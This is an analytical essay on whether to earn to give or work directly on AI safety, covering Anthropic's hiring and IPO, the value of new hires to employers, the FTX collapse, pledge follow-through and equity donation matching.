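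How much one recruit adds again depends on who would otherwise be hired, and the evidence from Anthropic is mixed. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported in August that some candidates were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching to help them get hired, so plenty of people evidently want the jobs. Yet the company had more than 500 open roles and was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, which suggests that people good enough to hire were scarce. An ordinary applicant is probably easy to replace, but a brilliant one may not be and would have more effect, whether good or bad.

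But the job may also do good directly. In 2023, 80,000 Hours said the advantages of working at an AI company included the chance to shape its approach to governance and many roles that could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. A safety researcher may find a flaw in a model before launch, and a manager may persuade colleagues to delay the release. Employees can also fund outside critics and researchers, although groups that depend on these gifts may become slower to criticise the donor's employer.

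Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a broader defence that he calls the "race to the top". He argues that one company can raise the standard for all of them by building AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. If he is right, even an engineer who works only on capabilities may be helping by keeping a more careful company at the front, but if he is wrong, the engineer is speeding up the AI race.

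Suppose an engineer does harmful work at a company and gives $100,000 a year to outside safety groups, enough at typical costs to pay one person for a year. Suppose also that a replacement would have done half of the engineer's work. The donations buy two years of safety work for every extra year of company work. For them to pass the 100-fold test, a year of safety work would have to do 50 times as much good as a year of company work does harm.

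Donating shares could change the result a great deal. An engineer who gave $5 million in shares after four years could pay for 50 years of safety work, against two extra years at the company, and the required factor would fall to four. This assumes that outside groups could hire enough good people.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real factor. In finance, 80,000 Hours could at least start from studies of economic losses. Here both the harm and the benefit are small changes in the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. The harm would be a side effect, which counts in the employee's favour, but it would fall on billions of people who have not consented to the risk.

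80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* currently answers "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks such a job is the best option for some readers, but that some of the roles might be extremely harmful. It warns that working at such a company can make it harder to think objectively about the risks, and tells people to judge both the role and the company and to be willing to leave. Koehler (2024) explained that events since the article's first version in June 2023 had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs, though it still thought some people should take them.

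This is more permissive than its general advice on harmful jobs. The difference is defensible for someone whose daily work reduces risk, but the general advice seems the better guide for an engineer who thinks their work is dangerous and relies on donations to make up for it.

### The interview question and the November 2026 statement

Amodei was reportedly concerned about whether Anthropic could retain staff who were committed to its mission when the financial incentives were so large. According to Fore, citing the news site Axios, the company has been asking candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, about admitting to the interviewer that this would not make them happy.

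The question is awkward for someone earning to give, because the planned donation would disappear if the stock fell to zero. Even a selfless employee therefore has a reason to hope that the company never stops. Pete Mills made a similar point about bankers whose gifts depend on their employers' profits. The question is also a weak test of character, because anyone can guess the approved answer and candidates are already paying for coaching. The report is evidence that the company's leaders see the problem, but weaker evidence that they have solved it.

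On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, opponents of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. The first signatories included the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

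In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reported that the Center more specifically accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, lobbying to weaken safety bills, and, in February, dropping its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. Those commitments were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

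Anthropic seems not to have replied publicly to the statement itself. But in October Amodei had answered similar criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reprints and assesses their exchange. Amodei conceded some mistakes, including in Anthropic's handling of a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He defended the change to the pause commitments as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions were costly but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

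The statement is only partly useful to someone deciding whether to work there. Its signatories disagree about AI, and some want it built as fast as possible, so their signatures don't show that they share a safety donor's fears. A company that is better than its competitors may also still be dangerous. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index with a grade of only C+, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (2026) reported, and the institute's chair and its president both signed the statement. Mowshowitz thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends largely on whether its methods can solve the technical problems. Someone who thinks they can could reasonably see a job there as useful work, with the donations as a further benefit, but someone who thinks the problems are far beyond those methods would be helping to build something they expect to go badly wrong.

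The dropped pause commitments matter most to employees who hope to improve the company from inside. Anthropic already had many safety-minded staff and weakened the policy anyway, although it might have done so sooner or gone further without them. An employee who wants to follow 80,000 Hours' advice to be willing to leave could decide when they join which broken promises would make them resign. Otherwise it is easy to stay another year to receive more shares, especially if they plan to give the shares to charity.

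## Donating compared with working on AI safety

An engineer who turns down a frontier AI company on moral grounds still has to choose between another well-paid job and direct work on AI safety. MacAskill's argument supplies the basic comparison, between what the donations would buy and how much better this person would do the job than the next candidate. Direct work wins when that gap is worth more than the donations. Anyone with a job offer can put the comparison in dollars and work out a break-even donation, the yearly gift at which both options would do equal good:

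*Break-even donation = (V − N) ÷ m + d*

- V is the value to the organisation of a year of this person's work, measured in donations.
- N is the same figure for the next candidate. The salary cancels out if the organisation would pay both people the same.
- m is how much good a dollar does at the best place this person could give, relative to a dollar given to the organisation. If the organisation is itself the best place to give, m is 1.
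- d is what the person would still donate out of the lower salary.

In an invented example, a software engineer could donate $90,000 a year from a job at an ordinary technology company. A group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities offers her a job at $130,000 a year, and she would donate $5,000 of that salary. The group values her work at $400,000 a year and the work of its second-choice candidate at $320,000. Her break-even donation is therefore $85,000 a year, which is the $80,000 difference in value plus the $5,000 she would give while working for the group. Earning to give comes out ahead by $5,000 a year, but that is far less than the likely error in these figures.

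Small changes to the example matter much more than that. If the group has no acceptable second choice, losing her would save it her salary but cost it all of her work, and the break-even donation rises to $275,000. If the second choice would otherwise take another safety job and do an extra $60,000 worth of good there, the break-even donation is $145,000. But if she knows of a project that would do twice as much good with each dollar as the group would, it falls to $45,000 and she should keep the well-paid job. An applicant can't know most of these numbers from outside the group, though she can ask it how close the hiring decision was and what it would do with another $90,000 a year.

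### The 2015 advice and the hiring surveys

In July 2015, 80,000 Hours tried to correct the impression that it wanted most people to earn to give. It asked four of its staff what share of altruistic graduates from good universities who are open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%.

Organisations in the movement reported more trouble finding people than finding money. Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years and would need talented people to spend them well. Research on developing AI responsibly had been extremely niche a couple of years earlier, but it already had major donors such as Elon Musk. 80,000 Hours also noted that many altruistic people would enjoy only a high-earning career, so those willing to do anything should probably choose something more neglected. It added that the shortage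 of people might be temporary, because fields as small as AI safety could later grow and absorb much more money.

In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford replied that the right share was closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%. He argued that each employee of an effective altruist organisation created enough good uses for money to absorb donations from many more donors. He said he wasn't confident in the answer, and a straw poll of four colleagues was not much stronger evidence.

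80,000 Hours then surveyed employers, mostly at a yearly forum in Oakland for the movement's leaders. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) covers 38 people, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) covers 37. The 2018 survey asked how much money they would need immediately to make up for a typical recent hire doing no work, for them or anyone else, for three years. The median answer was $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one. Nine of the 27 people who answered for senior hires said $10 million or more.

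Answers to other questions also suggested that organisations lacked talent more than funding. On a scale from 0 to 4, the 2018 respondents rated their organisations 2.8 for lack of talent and 1.5 for lack of funding. The median respondent in 2017 thought that doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling its pool of talent would let it do 40% more.

Only some of these organisations worked on AI, but one question in 2018 dealt with it directly. Eighteen people estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their median estimate was $2.5 million. Spread evenly over a twenty-year career, that is $125,000 a year, which a well-paid engineer might be able to donate.

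### Why the hiring figures were so high

*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* acknowledged that the organisations weren't hiring as fast as they could, though employers who really valued staff at these prices should have been. They had hired perhaps 30 to 50 people in the past year and sometimes turned away candidates who looked qualified. A commenter on *Survey of EA org leaders* called this the "talent paradox" and couldn't see why 80,000 Hours kept discouraging earning to give when so many people failed to get hired.

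80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) offered several explanations. The simplest was that the organisations' answers were wrong. Most respondents had spent a couple of minutes on the question, and it is easier to picture losing a colleague than everything a large donation could pay for. Another was that recent hires had already come through an expensive selection process, which the organisation would have to pay for again to replace them.

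The real differences between candidates could still be large, because managing people takes time. In an illustration from the same article, one candidate would produce $150,000 of value a year and the next $110,000, but either would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. The first is then worth $50,000 to the organisation and the second $10,000, a fivefold difference in value from a 36% difference in output.

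For donors, the most important explanation is that some of these organisations could raise money whenever they wanted. They would turn down a huge donation to keep a research assistant because they had little use for the money. This is a reason to give to a poorer organisation instead, not to stop earning to give. In the break-even formula, V and m are both high in this case. 80,000 Hours concluded that nobody should rely on the precise figures when choosing a career.

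The question was also the wrong one for an applicant, who needs to know how much better they are than the second choice. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked about this gap at a meeting of people who run or fund organisations in the movement.

| Survey | What the employer would lose | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, median | A recent hire, for three years | $250,000 | $1 million |
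| 2018, median | A recent hire, for three years | $450,000 | $3 million |
| 2024, mean | The first choice, with the second choice hired instead | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024, mean | The first choice, with the post left empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

The 2024 medians were much lower than the means because a few organisations gave very high answers. The medians were apparently the $50,000 and $225,000 quoted to Siobhan Ball, though 25 people took this survey, not seven.

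The 2024 question did not include a time period, so the figures presumably cover the hire's whole stay. If the hire stayed three years, the average gap would be about $30,000 a year for a junior post and $152,000 for a senior one. The hypothetical engineer, who can give $90,000, would do better to earn and donate than to take a typical junior post. For a senior post, the better choice depends on the employer, because the median gap is only $75,000 a year.

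These figures also have weaknesses. The respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, several found the hiring questions too difficult, and the organisers had chosen many of them for their work on the movement's public image and funding, not for their knowledge of AI. The gap also leaves out what people do after their first job. Respondents estimated that gaining someone like their typical junior hire was worth about $2 million to the movement over that person's lifetime, several times what the hire was worth to the employer.

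### From too much money to too little

In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. He thought the sum had grown by 37% a year since 2015, while the number of committed people had recently grown by 10–20% a year. Donors were giving away only about 1% of the money each year. Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang" and thought it was largest in work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety.

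Todd estimated that a new donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to match one more good grantmaker, research leader or founder of a large project. For an extra person in a supporting role, such as a research assistant or an operations specialist, he estimated $400,000 to $4 million a year. Even the bottom of that range is more than ten times the yearly gap for junior posts in the 2024 survey. This is partly because Todd valued an additional person, who might fill a post that would otherwise stay empty, while the survey compared two people who both wanted the same post.

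Todd encouraged people early in their careers to consider other options "very seriously" before earning to give, and people already earning to give to consider switching. He made exceptions for people with personal constraints or unusually high earnings, and for those who couldn't find a direct role that suited them.

The estimate depended heavily on two fortunes. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion and the founders of FTX for $16.5 billion, and Todd warned that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80%. FTX's value fell to nothing in November 2022, after some people had already left earning-to-give jobs expecting FTX money.

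Within days of FTX's collapse, Lewars (2022) urged the effective altruism movement to find more donors at every level and to "celebrate and encourage earning to give" (*What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*). Earning to give became more popular among effective altruists over the next two years, though the EA Survey doesn't show why.

In May 2023, 80,000 Hours stopped listing the founding of new projects among its priority career paths, partly because there was less money to fund them. It also became more sceptical of "highly ambitious" earning to give (80,000 Hours, 2023). It had once held up Sam Bankman-Fried as a good example of this, but now used him as a warning. FTX's collapse had made ordinary donations more valuable, but it had also discredited the most famous person earning to give.

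### Short of money or short of people

By January 2025, Todd himself was recommending AI safety to donors. Todd (2025) argued in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that funding had not kept up with the field's growth since the release of ChatGPT. More than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and the rationality community around the website LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the United States also went without its funding because they didn't want to appear under American influence.

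Todd had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder. He estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to win a grant there. If the engineer gave to such groups, and the job offer came from a group that Good Ventures did support, her break-even donation would fall from $85,000 to between about $32,000 and $58,000. The fund gave out more than $19 million, exceeding the planned $5–15 million, but Todd thought it still left good projects without enough money.

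A month later, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (2025) instead encouraged people to work on AI safety projects, writing that there had never been a better time to do so, partly because funders were willing to pay for them. In spring 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the field was short of talent, especially grantmakers, rather than money.

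These claims are compatible because they describe different organisations. A research group that Good Ventures likes may have enough money but no suitable applicants, while a think tank in Paris or a conservative policy group in Washington may have good applicants but no money to pay them. A shortage of grantmakers can also leave projects without money, because a good proposal goes unfunded if nobody has time to assess it, however much the funder has left to spend.

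"Talent" is also too broad a word. In the 2018 survey, machine learning and AI expertise got 30 mentions as a skill that organisations or the movement needed, while software development got 6. 80,000 Hours later decided that its talk of "talent gaps" had confused people and that it should name the specific skills a problem needs. An engineer who reads that AI safety is short of people would still need to find out whether that includes engineers.

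An organisation can be short of both staff and money. The groups in the 2024 survey, which valued their hires so highly, also said that together they could use another $86 million over the following year. Rethink Priorities had asked them to count only spending at least half as cost-effective as their current marginal spending. So even organisations that badly want better staff can find good uses for donations, although each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

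The engineer has to compare the best job she can get with the best donation she can make, and these will often involve different organisations. She might turn down the well-funded group and donate to the think tank, or she might join the group because the next-best candidate is much worse than she is. She can't decide this from a general claim that the field needs people or money.

### Combining earning with direct work

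Few people have to choose permanently between donating and working on AI safety. In 2015, 80,000 Hours argued against earning to give in the long term but still recommended some well-paid jobs, because jobs that teach useful skills often pay well. Its example was consulting, which gives a graduate a network and a business education, leads on to policy or charity work, and pays enough to donate from the start. A few years of machine learning engineering might offer similar benefits to someone who plans to work on AI safety. A job that pays well but teaches nothing the field needs is a worse first step, even if it allows larger donations.

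The drawback of this plan is delay. In 2018 the median leader said that one good hire now was worth two of the same ability arriving two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. For donations the rate was 16%. 80,000 Hours had serious concerns about both figures, and some respondents had misunderstood the question about hires. Taken at face value, though, the figures favour working first and earning later. Anyone who expects very powerful AI soon has a further reason not to spend a decade preparing. 80,000 Hours has shifted its career advice towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) because it thinks helping the transition to it go well is so important.

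People who work directly on AI safety can donate too. The engineer's $5,000 is much less than the $90,000 she could give, but it comes on top of her work. Safety researchers at frontier companies can give much more from their shares.

People can also move from earning to direct work later, as Jeff Kaufman did, but getting hired is difficult. In 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated that any one application to an effective altruist organisation had a less than 10% chance of success, sometimes much less, with only 20 to 40 openings a year. It still advised people to apply, as a way to learn whether the work suited them, and to apply for other kinds of jobs as well. The break-even calculation only matters to someone with an offer. Everyone else can earn to give in the meantime, and for some it will be the better option permanently.

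### Small donors beside much richer ones

People now starting their careers have to consider that Anthropic's staff and founders may soon give far more than salaried donors could. In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) wrote in February that it was "a great time" to move into direct work, especially by founding organisations that could use large sums well later. People who join now would also have the experience to fill senior posts when the money arrives. Anschell expected that earning to give would become relatively less valuable, and thought it plausible that doubling the money in a field would halve the good done by the next dollar.

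In the engineer's case, if a dollar were worth half as much, the testing group would want twice as many dollars in exchange for the same work. Her break-even donation would rise from $85,000 to $165,000, and she should then take the job. Anschell was writing when Anthropic was rumoured to be worth $350 billion. It listed in November at about $1.5 trillion, which strengthens the argument if its staff keep their pledges.

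The timing of donations also matters. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Kaufman imagined a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. Moving $100,000 of his own giving from next year to this year would raise this year's budget by 9%, whereas the same gift would add only 1% next year. His example is about when to donate, but it also bears on careers. Someone who already has a high salary can give before most of the new money arrives, while a graduate who needs several years to reach that salary will mostly give afterwards.

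Small donors still have some advantages over billionaires. Todd compared them to angel investors, who back a company before large funds have heard of it. Coefficient Giving can easily miss a new group that needs less than $250,000, or a person who needs an answer within a week. A donor who knows the people involved can pay for the first year and then tell a large funder about the group. This takes time and judgment as well as money, so a busy engineer who gives to a well-known charity shouldn't expect the same results.

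Some work will probably stay short of money because the new donors don't want to support it. A commenter on Kaufman's post doubted that Anthropic's listing would help anyone who wanted to fund campaigns to pause AI development. Organisations that rely on one foundation for most of their budget may also value a second source of money because it makes them more independent.

Anschell expected personal political donations to become relatively more valuable because the law caps how much each person can give, however rich they are. A billionaire can outspend a thousand engineers on research, but can't legally give as much as they can in capped political donations.

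A new graduate with a good offer in AI safety should usually take it, and one without an offer can earn while continuing to apply. Earning to give makes the most sense as a long-term plan for people who can already give a lot, or who want to fund something that Good Ventures and Anthropic's donors are likely to leave out. Todd expected the most pressing gaps of early 2025 to be better covered within a couple of years, so people in the second group will have to keep checking that their cause still needs the money.

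## Why promised donations fail to arrive

Comparisons between donating and direct work assume that the money arrives. The engineer could give $90,000 a year, slightly more than her break-even donation of $85,000, but she loses that advantage if there is more than about a 6% chance that she gives nothing in a typical year. Charity workers lose interest in their cause too, but the charity can then spend the salary on someone else, whereas it loses the money when a donor loses interest.

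### How many pledgers keep giving

Giving What We Can has the most data on whether promised donations arrive, because it asks people who take its 10% Pledge to record their gifts. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) analysed the records of people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023. In their first year, 59.4% recorded a donation. The share fell to about 29% after five years, then levelled off at just under 28%. Recent pledgers who kept recording gifts gave a fairly steady average of about $8,500 a year.

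Pledgers with no recorded donations may still have donated, because the pledge doesn't require anyone to report, and some long-standing pledgers say publicly that they give every year but never get round to recording it. Whitfield therefore surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing for 2023. Only about a tenth replied, and 28 of those 48 said they had given. Whitfield suspected that donors were more likely to reply than non-donors, and so followed up with 50 people who hadn't replied. Six of them reported giving nothing, and two said they had donated but didn't give an amount.

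If those six are typical, only about 40% of pledgers gave anything to highly effective charities in 2023, but six people is a very small sample. (One sentence puts the share who didn't give at 40%, but the evaluation's own figures imply about 60%.) Most of those who replied said they had lacked income that year or meant to give later, so a year without a gift isn't always a broken pledge. Giving What We Can says it has no reliable estimate of how many pledgers keep their promise. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out even faster than Whitfield had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time.

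Surveys of effective altruists suggest higher rates of follow-through. Wildeford (2019), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, found that 52% of self-declared pledgers gave at least a tenth of their income in 2017, excluding students and people who earned $10,000 or less. Averaging 2015 and 2016, which allows for donors who combine two years' gifts into one, raised the share to 69%. Pledgers who fell short gave 4.5% of their income, compared with 2.4% among non-pledgers who also gave less than a tenth. High earners kept the pledge more often than low earners, and people earning to give kept it more often than charity workers. But as Jeff Kaufman pointed out in the comments, pledgers who have drifted away from the movement mostly don't fill in its survey, so the true figure is probably much lower.

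### Small studies of value drift

Effective altruists call the loss of altruistic motivation "value drift". Joey Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, tried to measure it among 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. Sixteen had been giving about half their income or making a similar commitment through their work, and nine were still doing so five years later. Of the 22 whose commitment was closer to a tenth of their income, eight had kept it up. Savoie classified these contacts himself. He counted any large reduction as drift, and most of the seven who left the first group fell only to the level of the second.

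Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, reviewed six estimates and found much lower rates among people with close ties to the movement. Of 69 people on the attendance list for a weekend retreat in 2014, about ten had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Of the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2011 team, three had dropped out after nine years. (Matt Wage, the trader, was on that team, and one commenter believed that he was still giving about half his income in 2018.)

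These samples are small too, and Todd and his colleagues relied partly on their own knowledge of the people in them. People counted as dropouts only if they had left both the community and any career it considered high-impact, so someone who only gave less would not count. Overall, Todd guessed that about 10% of the most committed members would leave or cut back over five years, as would about 40% of Giving What We Can members with no other involvement. He noted, two years before FTX collapsed, that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal.

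Even a low yearly dropout rate adds up over a career. Suppose a donor plans to give $10,000 a year for 35 years, certainly makes the first gift, and then has a fixed chance *d* each year of stopping for good. The expected total is:

*$10,000 × (1 − (1 − d)³⁵) ÷ d*

| Yearly dropout rate | Roughly matches | Expected years of giving | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The promise | 35 | $350,000 |
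| 2% | Todd's guess for the most committed | 25.3 | $253,000 |
| 5% | Giving What We Can's estimate in 2014 | 16.7 | $167,000 |
| 10% | Todd's guess for pledgers with no other involvement | 9.7 | $97,000 |
| 18% | Savoie's contacts at the 10% level | 5.6 | $56,000 |

If 5% of pledgers stop giving each year, more than half the promised money never arrives. A fixed rate probably overstates the later losses, because someone who has given for ten years is less likely to stop than a newcomer. Whitfield's curve levels off to account for this, but it still implies only about 10.4 years of recorded giving per pledger out of 35. At $8,491 a year, that is about $88,000, or roughly $100,000 after an adjustment for unrecorded gifts. A pledger who gave $8,491 in each of the 35 years would give nearly $300,000. Whitfield had only ten years of data, so the remaining 25 years are an extrapolation.

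There is less evidence on why people stop. Jurczyk interviewed 18 members for *Value drift in the effective altruism movement* (2019), and those who had drifted often blamed lost contact with the community, competing values or burnout. Jurczyk acknowledged that the people who volunteered for interviews were more involved than the average member and so less likely to have drifted. Savoie advised leaving as little as possible to future willpower. A donor can have an employer send part of each month's pay straight to charity. Someone who hasn't decided where to give can use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose money can't go back to the donor.

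### Pledges that pay out late

Whether entrepreneurs fulfil their pledges depends on what happens to their company as well as on their motivation. Members of the charity Founders Pledge promise to donate a share of what they personally receive when they sell their business. EA Funds describes this promise as legally binding, which the 10% Pledge is not.

By October 2024, Founders Pledge members had pledged $10.3 billion and donated $1.4 billion. Six months later, Founders Pledge put the totals at more than $11.5 billion and $1.5 billion, so members had paid about 13% of what they had promised. Its *Impact Summary* puts payments at more than $1.7 billion by March 2026. Its *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of* gives a figure of over $2 billion, which may include money that members have set aside for charity but not yet granted. Founders Pledge reports that members contributed $359 million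 and granted $297 million in 2025.

Members owe the money only when they sell, so the unpaid 87% is mostly not a sign of bad faith. Until then, the pledge is a share of a company's value on paper. Some of those companies will fail, and a court can't enforce a pledge when there are no proceeds to share. At the 2025 rate of contributions, members would need about 32 years to pay $11.5 billion.

Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge already have their fortunes, yet they also give slowly. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010. Signers promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills, but the pledge isn't legally binding. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, reviewed the 57 American individuals, couples and families who had signed in the first year. Only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold,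 had given away half their wealth, according to InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett’s Giving Pledge is 15 years old*. Of the 22 signers who had died, eight had kept the promise. The wealth of the 32 who were still billionaires had grown by 283%.

Fortune (2025) reported that the original signers had nonetheless donated about $206 billion. Roughly 80% of it went to private foundations, which can hold money for years before a working charity receives any. In 2023, 44 of these foundations held $120 billion and paid out a median of 9.2%.

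A Giving Pledge spokesperson called the think tank's report misleading for leaving out gifts to foundations, according to Fortune (2026). That complaint doesn't seem to apply to the report's count of kept pledges, which includes the Arnolds, who gave mostly to their own foundation. A better defence is that living signers have until they die to give, so few have broken the promise yet. Some may withdraw it. In March 2026 Fortune reported that the investor Peter Thiel was urging billionaires to abandon the pledge. George Soros, who never signed, had distributed $21 billion of the $32 billion he had committed by 2024.

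### FTX and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's promises failed because much of the money behind them belonged to other people. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he heard the case for earning to give from MacAskill. He took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and gave about half his salary to charity. In 2017 he left to found Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and in 2019 he started the exchange FTX. Investors valued it at $32 billion in early 2022. He said he would give away nearly everything, and that June he signed the Giving Pledge.

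The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety among its main causes. Its staff planned to give at least $100 million in the first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million in 262 grants and investments. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, received $5 million, and the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, received $1.25 million. FTX entities also paid the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million between May and September.

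In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a digital token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay them, because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. It halted withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy three days later. On 10 November the Future Fund's team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

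A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled in 2026 that many people had quit earning-to-give jobs to start AI safety organisations, and that the FTX money disappeared a few months later. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly career decisions they would regret without that money, but nobody seems to have counted. The commenter also thought FTX's collapse left the field with its old level of funding and many more people competing for it, so projects had to meet a much higher standard to win a grant.

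Organisations that had already received their grants could lose them too. Bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover some of the payments it made before it collapsed (clawback). Gifts are especially exposed because the company received nothing of equal value in return. A charity may therefore have to repay money that it accepted in good faith and has already spent. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its grant. In 2023 FTX's new managers asked a court for records of the company's payments to the Center for AI Safety.

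A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants, but it also raised its standard for new ones. Effective Ventures began turning its projects into independent organisations, so that a legal claim against one no longer threatens the others. Whitfield records that this separation added to Giving What We Can's costs in 2023 and 2024. Coefficient Giving has since opened its funds to outside donors and asked more funders to support AI safety alongside it, so that the field depends less on a single fortune. These changes limit the damage from another collapse, but a charity can still hire staff before the money it was promised arrives.

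### How Anthropic's wealth compares with FTX's

Many AI safety groups now hope for donations from Anthropic's founders and staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) reported several reasons to expect a better outcome. Anthropic earns real revenue from a real product. Kaufman argued that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. For a charity that has already received the money, this is the most important difference. A fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink future gifts but not past ones.

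Another difference is that Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and its foundation, while thousands of Anthropic employees can each choose when to sell and where to give. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors.

The main resemblance is that many gifts depend on one company. If a thousand donors with unrelated jobs each have a 5% chance of stopping each year, their total giving will fall by about 5% a year, and a charity can plan for that. But if they all hold Anthropic shares and the price halves, the value of their planned gifts halves at once. Recipients who had budgeted for the higher price would be in much the same position as the Future Fund's grantees, though they wouldn't face clawbacks.

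Anthropic's donors can also change their minds, since the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth is apparently not legally binding. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that value drift had already affected some of the movement's leading figures. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and another critic, mostly trusts Anthropic's employees to keep their word. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, expects them to follow through eventually, if only because few people want to leave a child $14 billion. But he said the very rich tend to give little at first, partly because they are busy.

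None of the three offered data on Anthropic's own staff. The Giving Pledge's record fits Callahan's prediction best, since its signers have given large sums, but slowly and mostly to foundations. A gift that arrives in ten years does little for a small AI safety group with six months of funding.

In spring 2026 an Anthropic employee warned against hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on the company going public. Similar caution makes sense for anyone thinking of leaving a well-paid job for a post that a donor has pledged to fund. Before resigning, it makes sense to ask how many months of salary the organisation already has in the bank and who would pay if the donor didn't.

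## How shares in AI companies become donations

Someone who pledges part of their salary can donate it as soon as they are paid, but an Anthropic employee who pledges shares has to earn them first, then transfer them and wait until the company's rules allow a sale. A charity can use the money to pay a researcher only after someone has sold the shares and approved a grant.

### From a share award to a pledge

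An AI company typically promises a new employee shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, and hands them over in stages, often over four years. A share vests when the employee has worked long enough to own it. Someone who leaves halfway through a four-year schedule normally keeps about half.

Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, its staff had few chances to sell even vested shares, while charities needed cash. Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025) suggested that an outside donor could pay the charity immediately and take over the employee's financial interest in the shares, through a system that the funding platform Manifund would run. In its example, an employee wants $100,000 to go to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and contributes $25,000 of stock, which a 3-to-1 company match would raise to $100,000. Anthropic showed little interest, and by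 April 2025 it was working on a different arrangement using donor-advised funds.

Investors can also donate unlisted shares. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who finance Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit that they have not named, so as not to profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times (cited in Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That completed the gift, but a nonprofit has to find a buyer for unlisted shares before it can spend their value.

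### The equity match

Anthropic has an equity donation programme in which employees pledge some of their stock and the company promises to add shares of its own. About half the staff take part, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Under the plan documents that Anthropic filed for its listing, the company adds three shares for every share from staff who joined by 2024 and one for every share from later hires. The 3-to-1 match covers up to half of an employee's stock, and the 1-to-1 match covers up to a quarter.

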